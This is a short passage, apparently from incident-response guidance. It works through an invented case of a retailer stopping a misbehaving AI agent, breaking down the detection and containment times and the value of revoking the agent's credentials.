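In this invented example, the time to detect and the time to contain are both 70 minutes. Turning the agent off took only five minutes, so a faster switch would save little time. The retailer could save up to 35 minutes by letting the employee on duty stop the agent, and up to another 30 by having that person revoke the credentials at the same time. If the colleague had stopped timing at 20:50, when the agent stopped, the time to contain would have left out the half hour in which a thief could still have used the agent's credentials.
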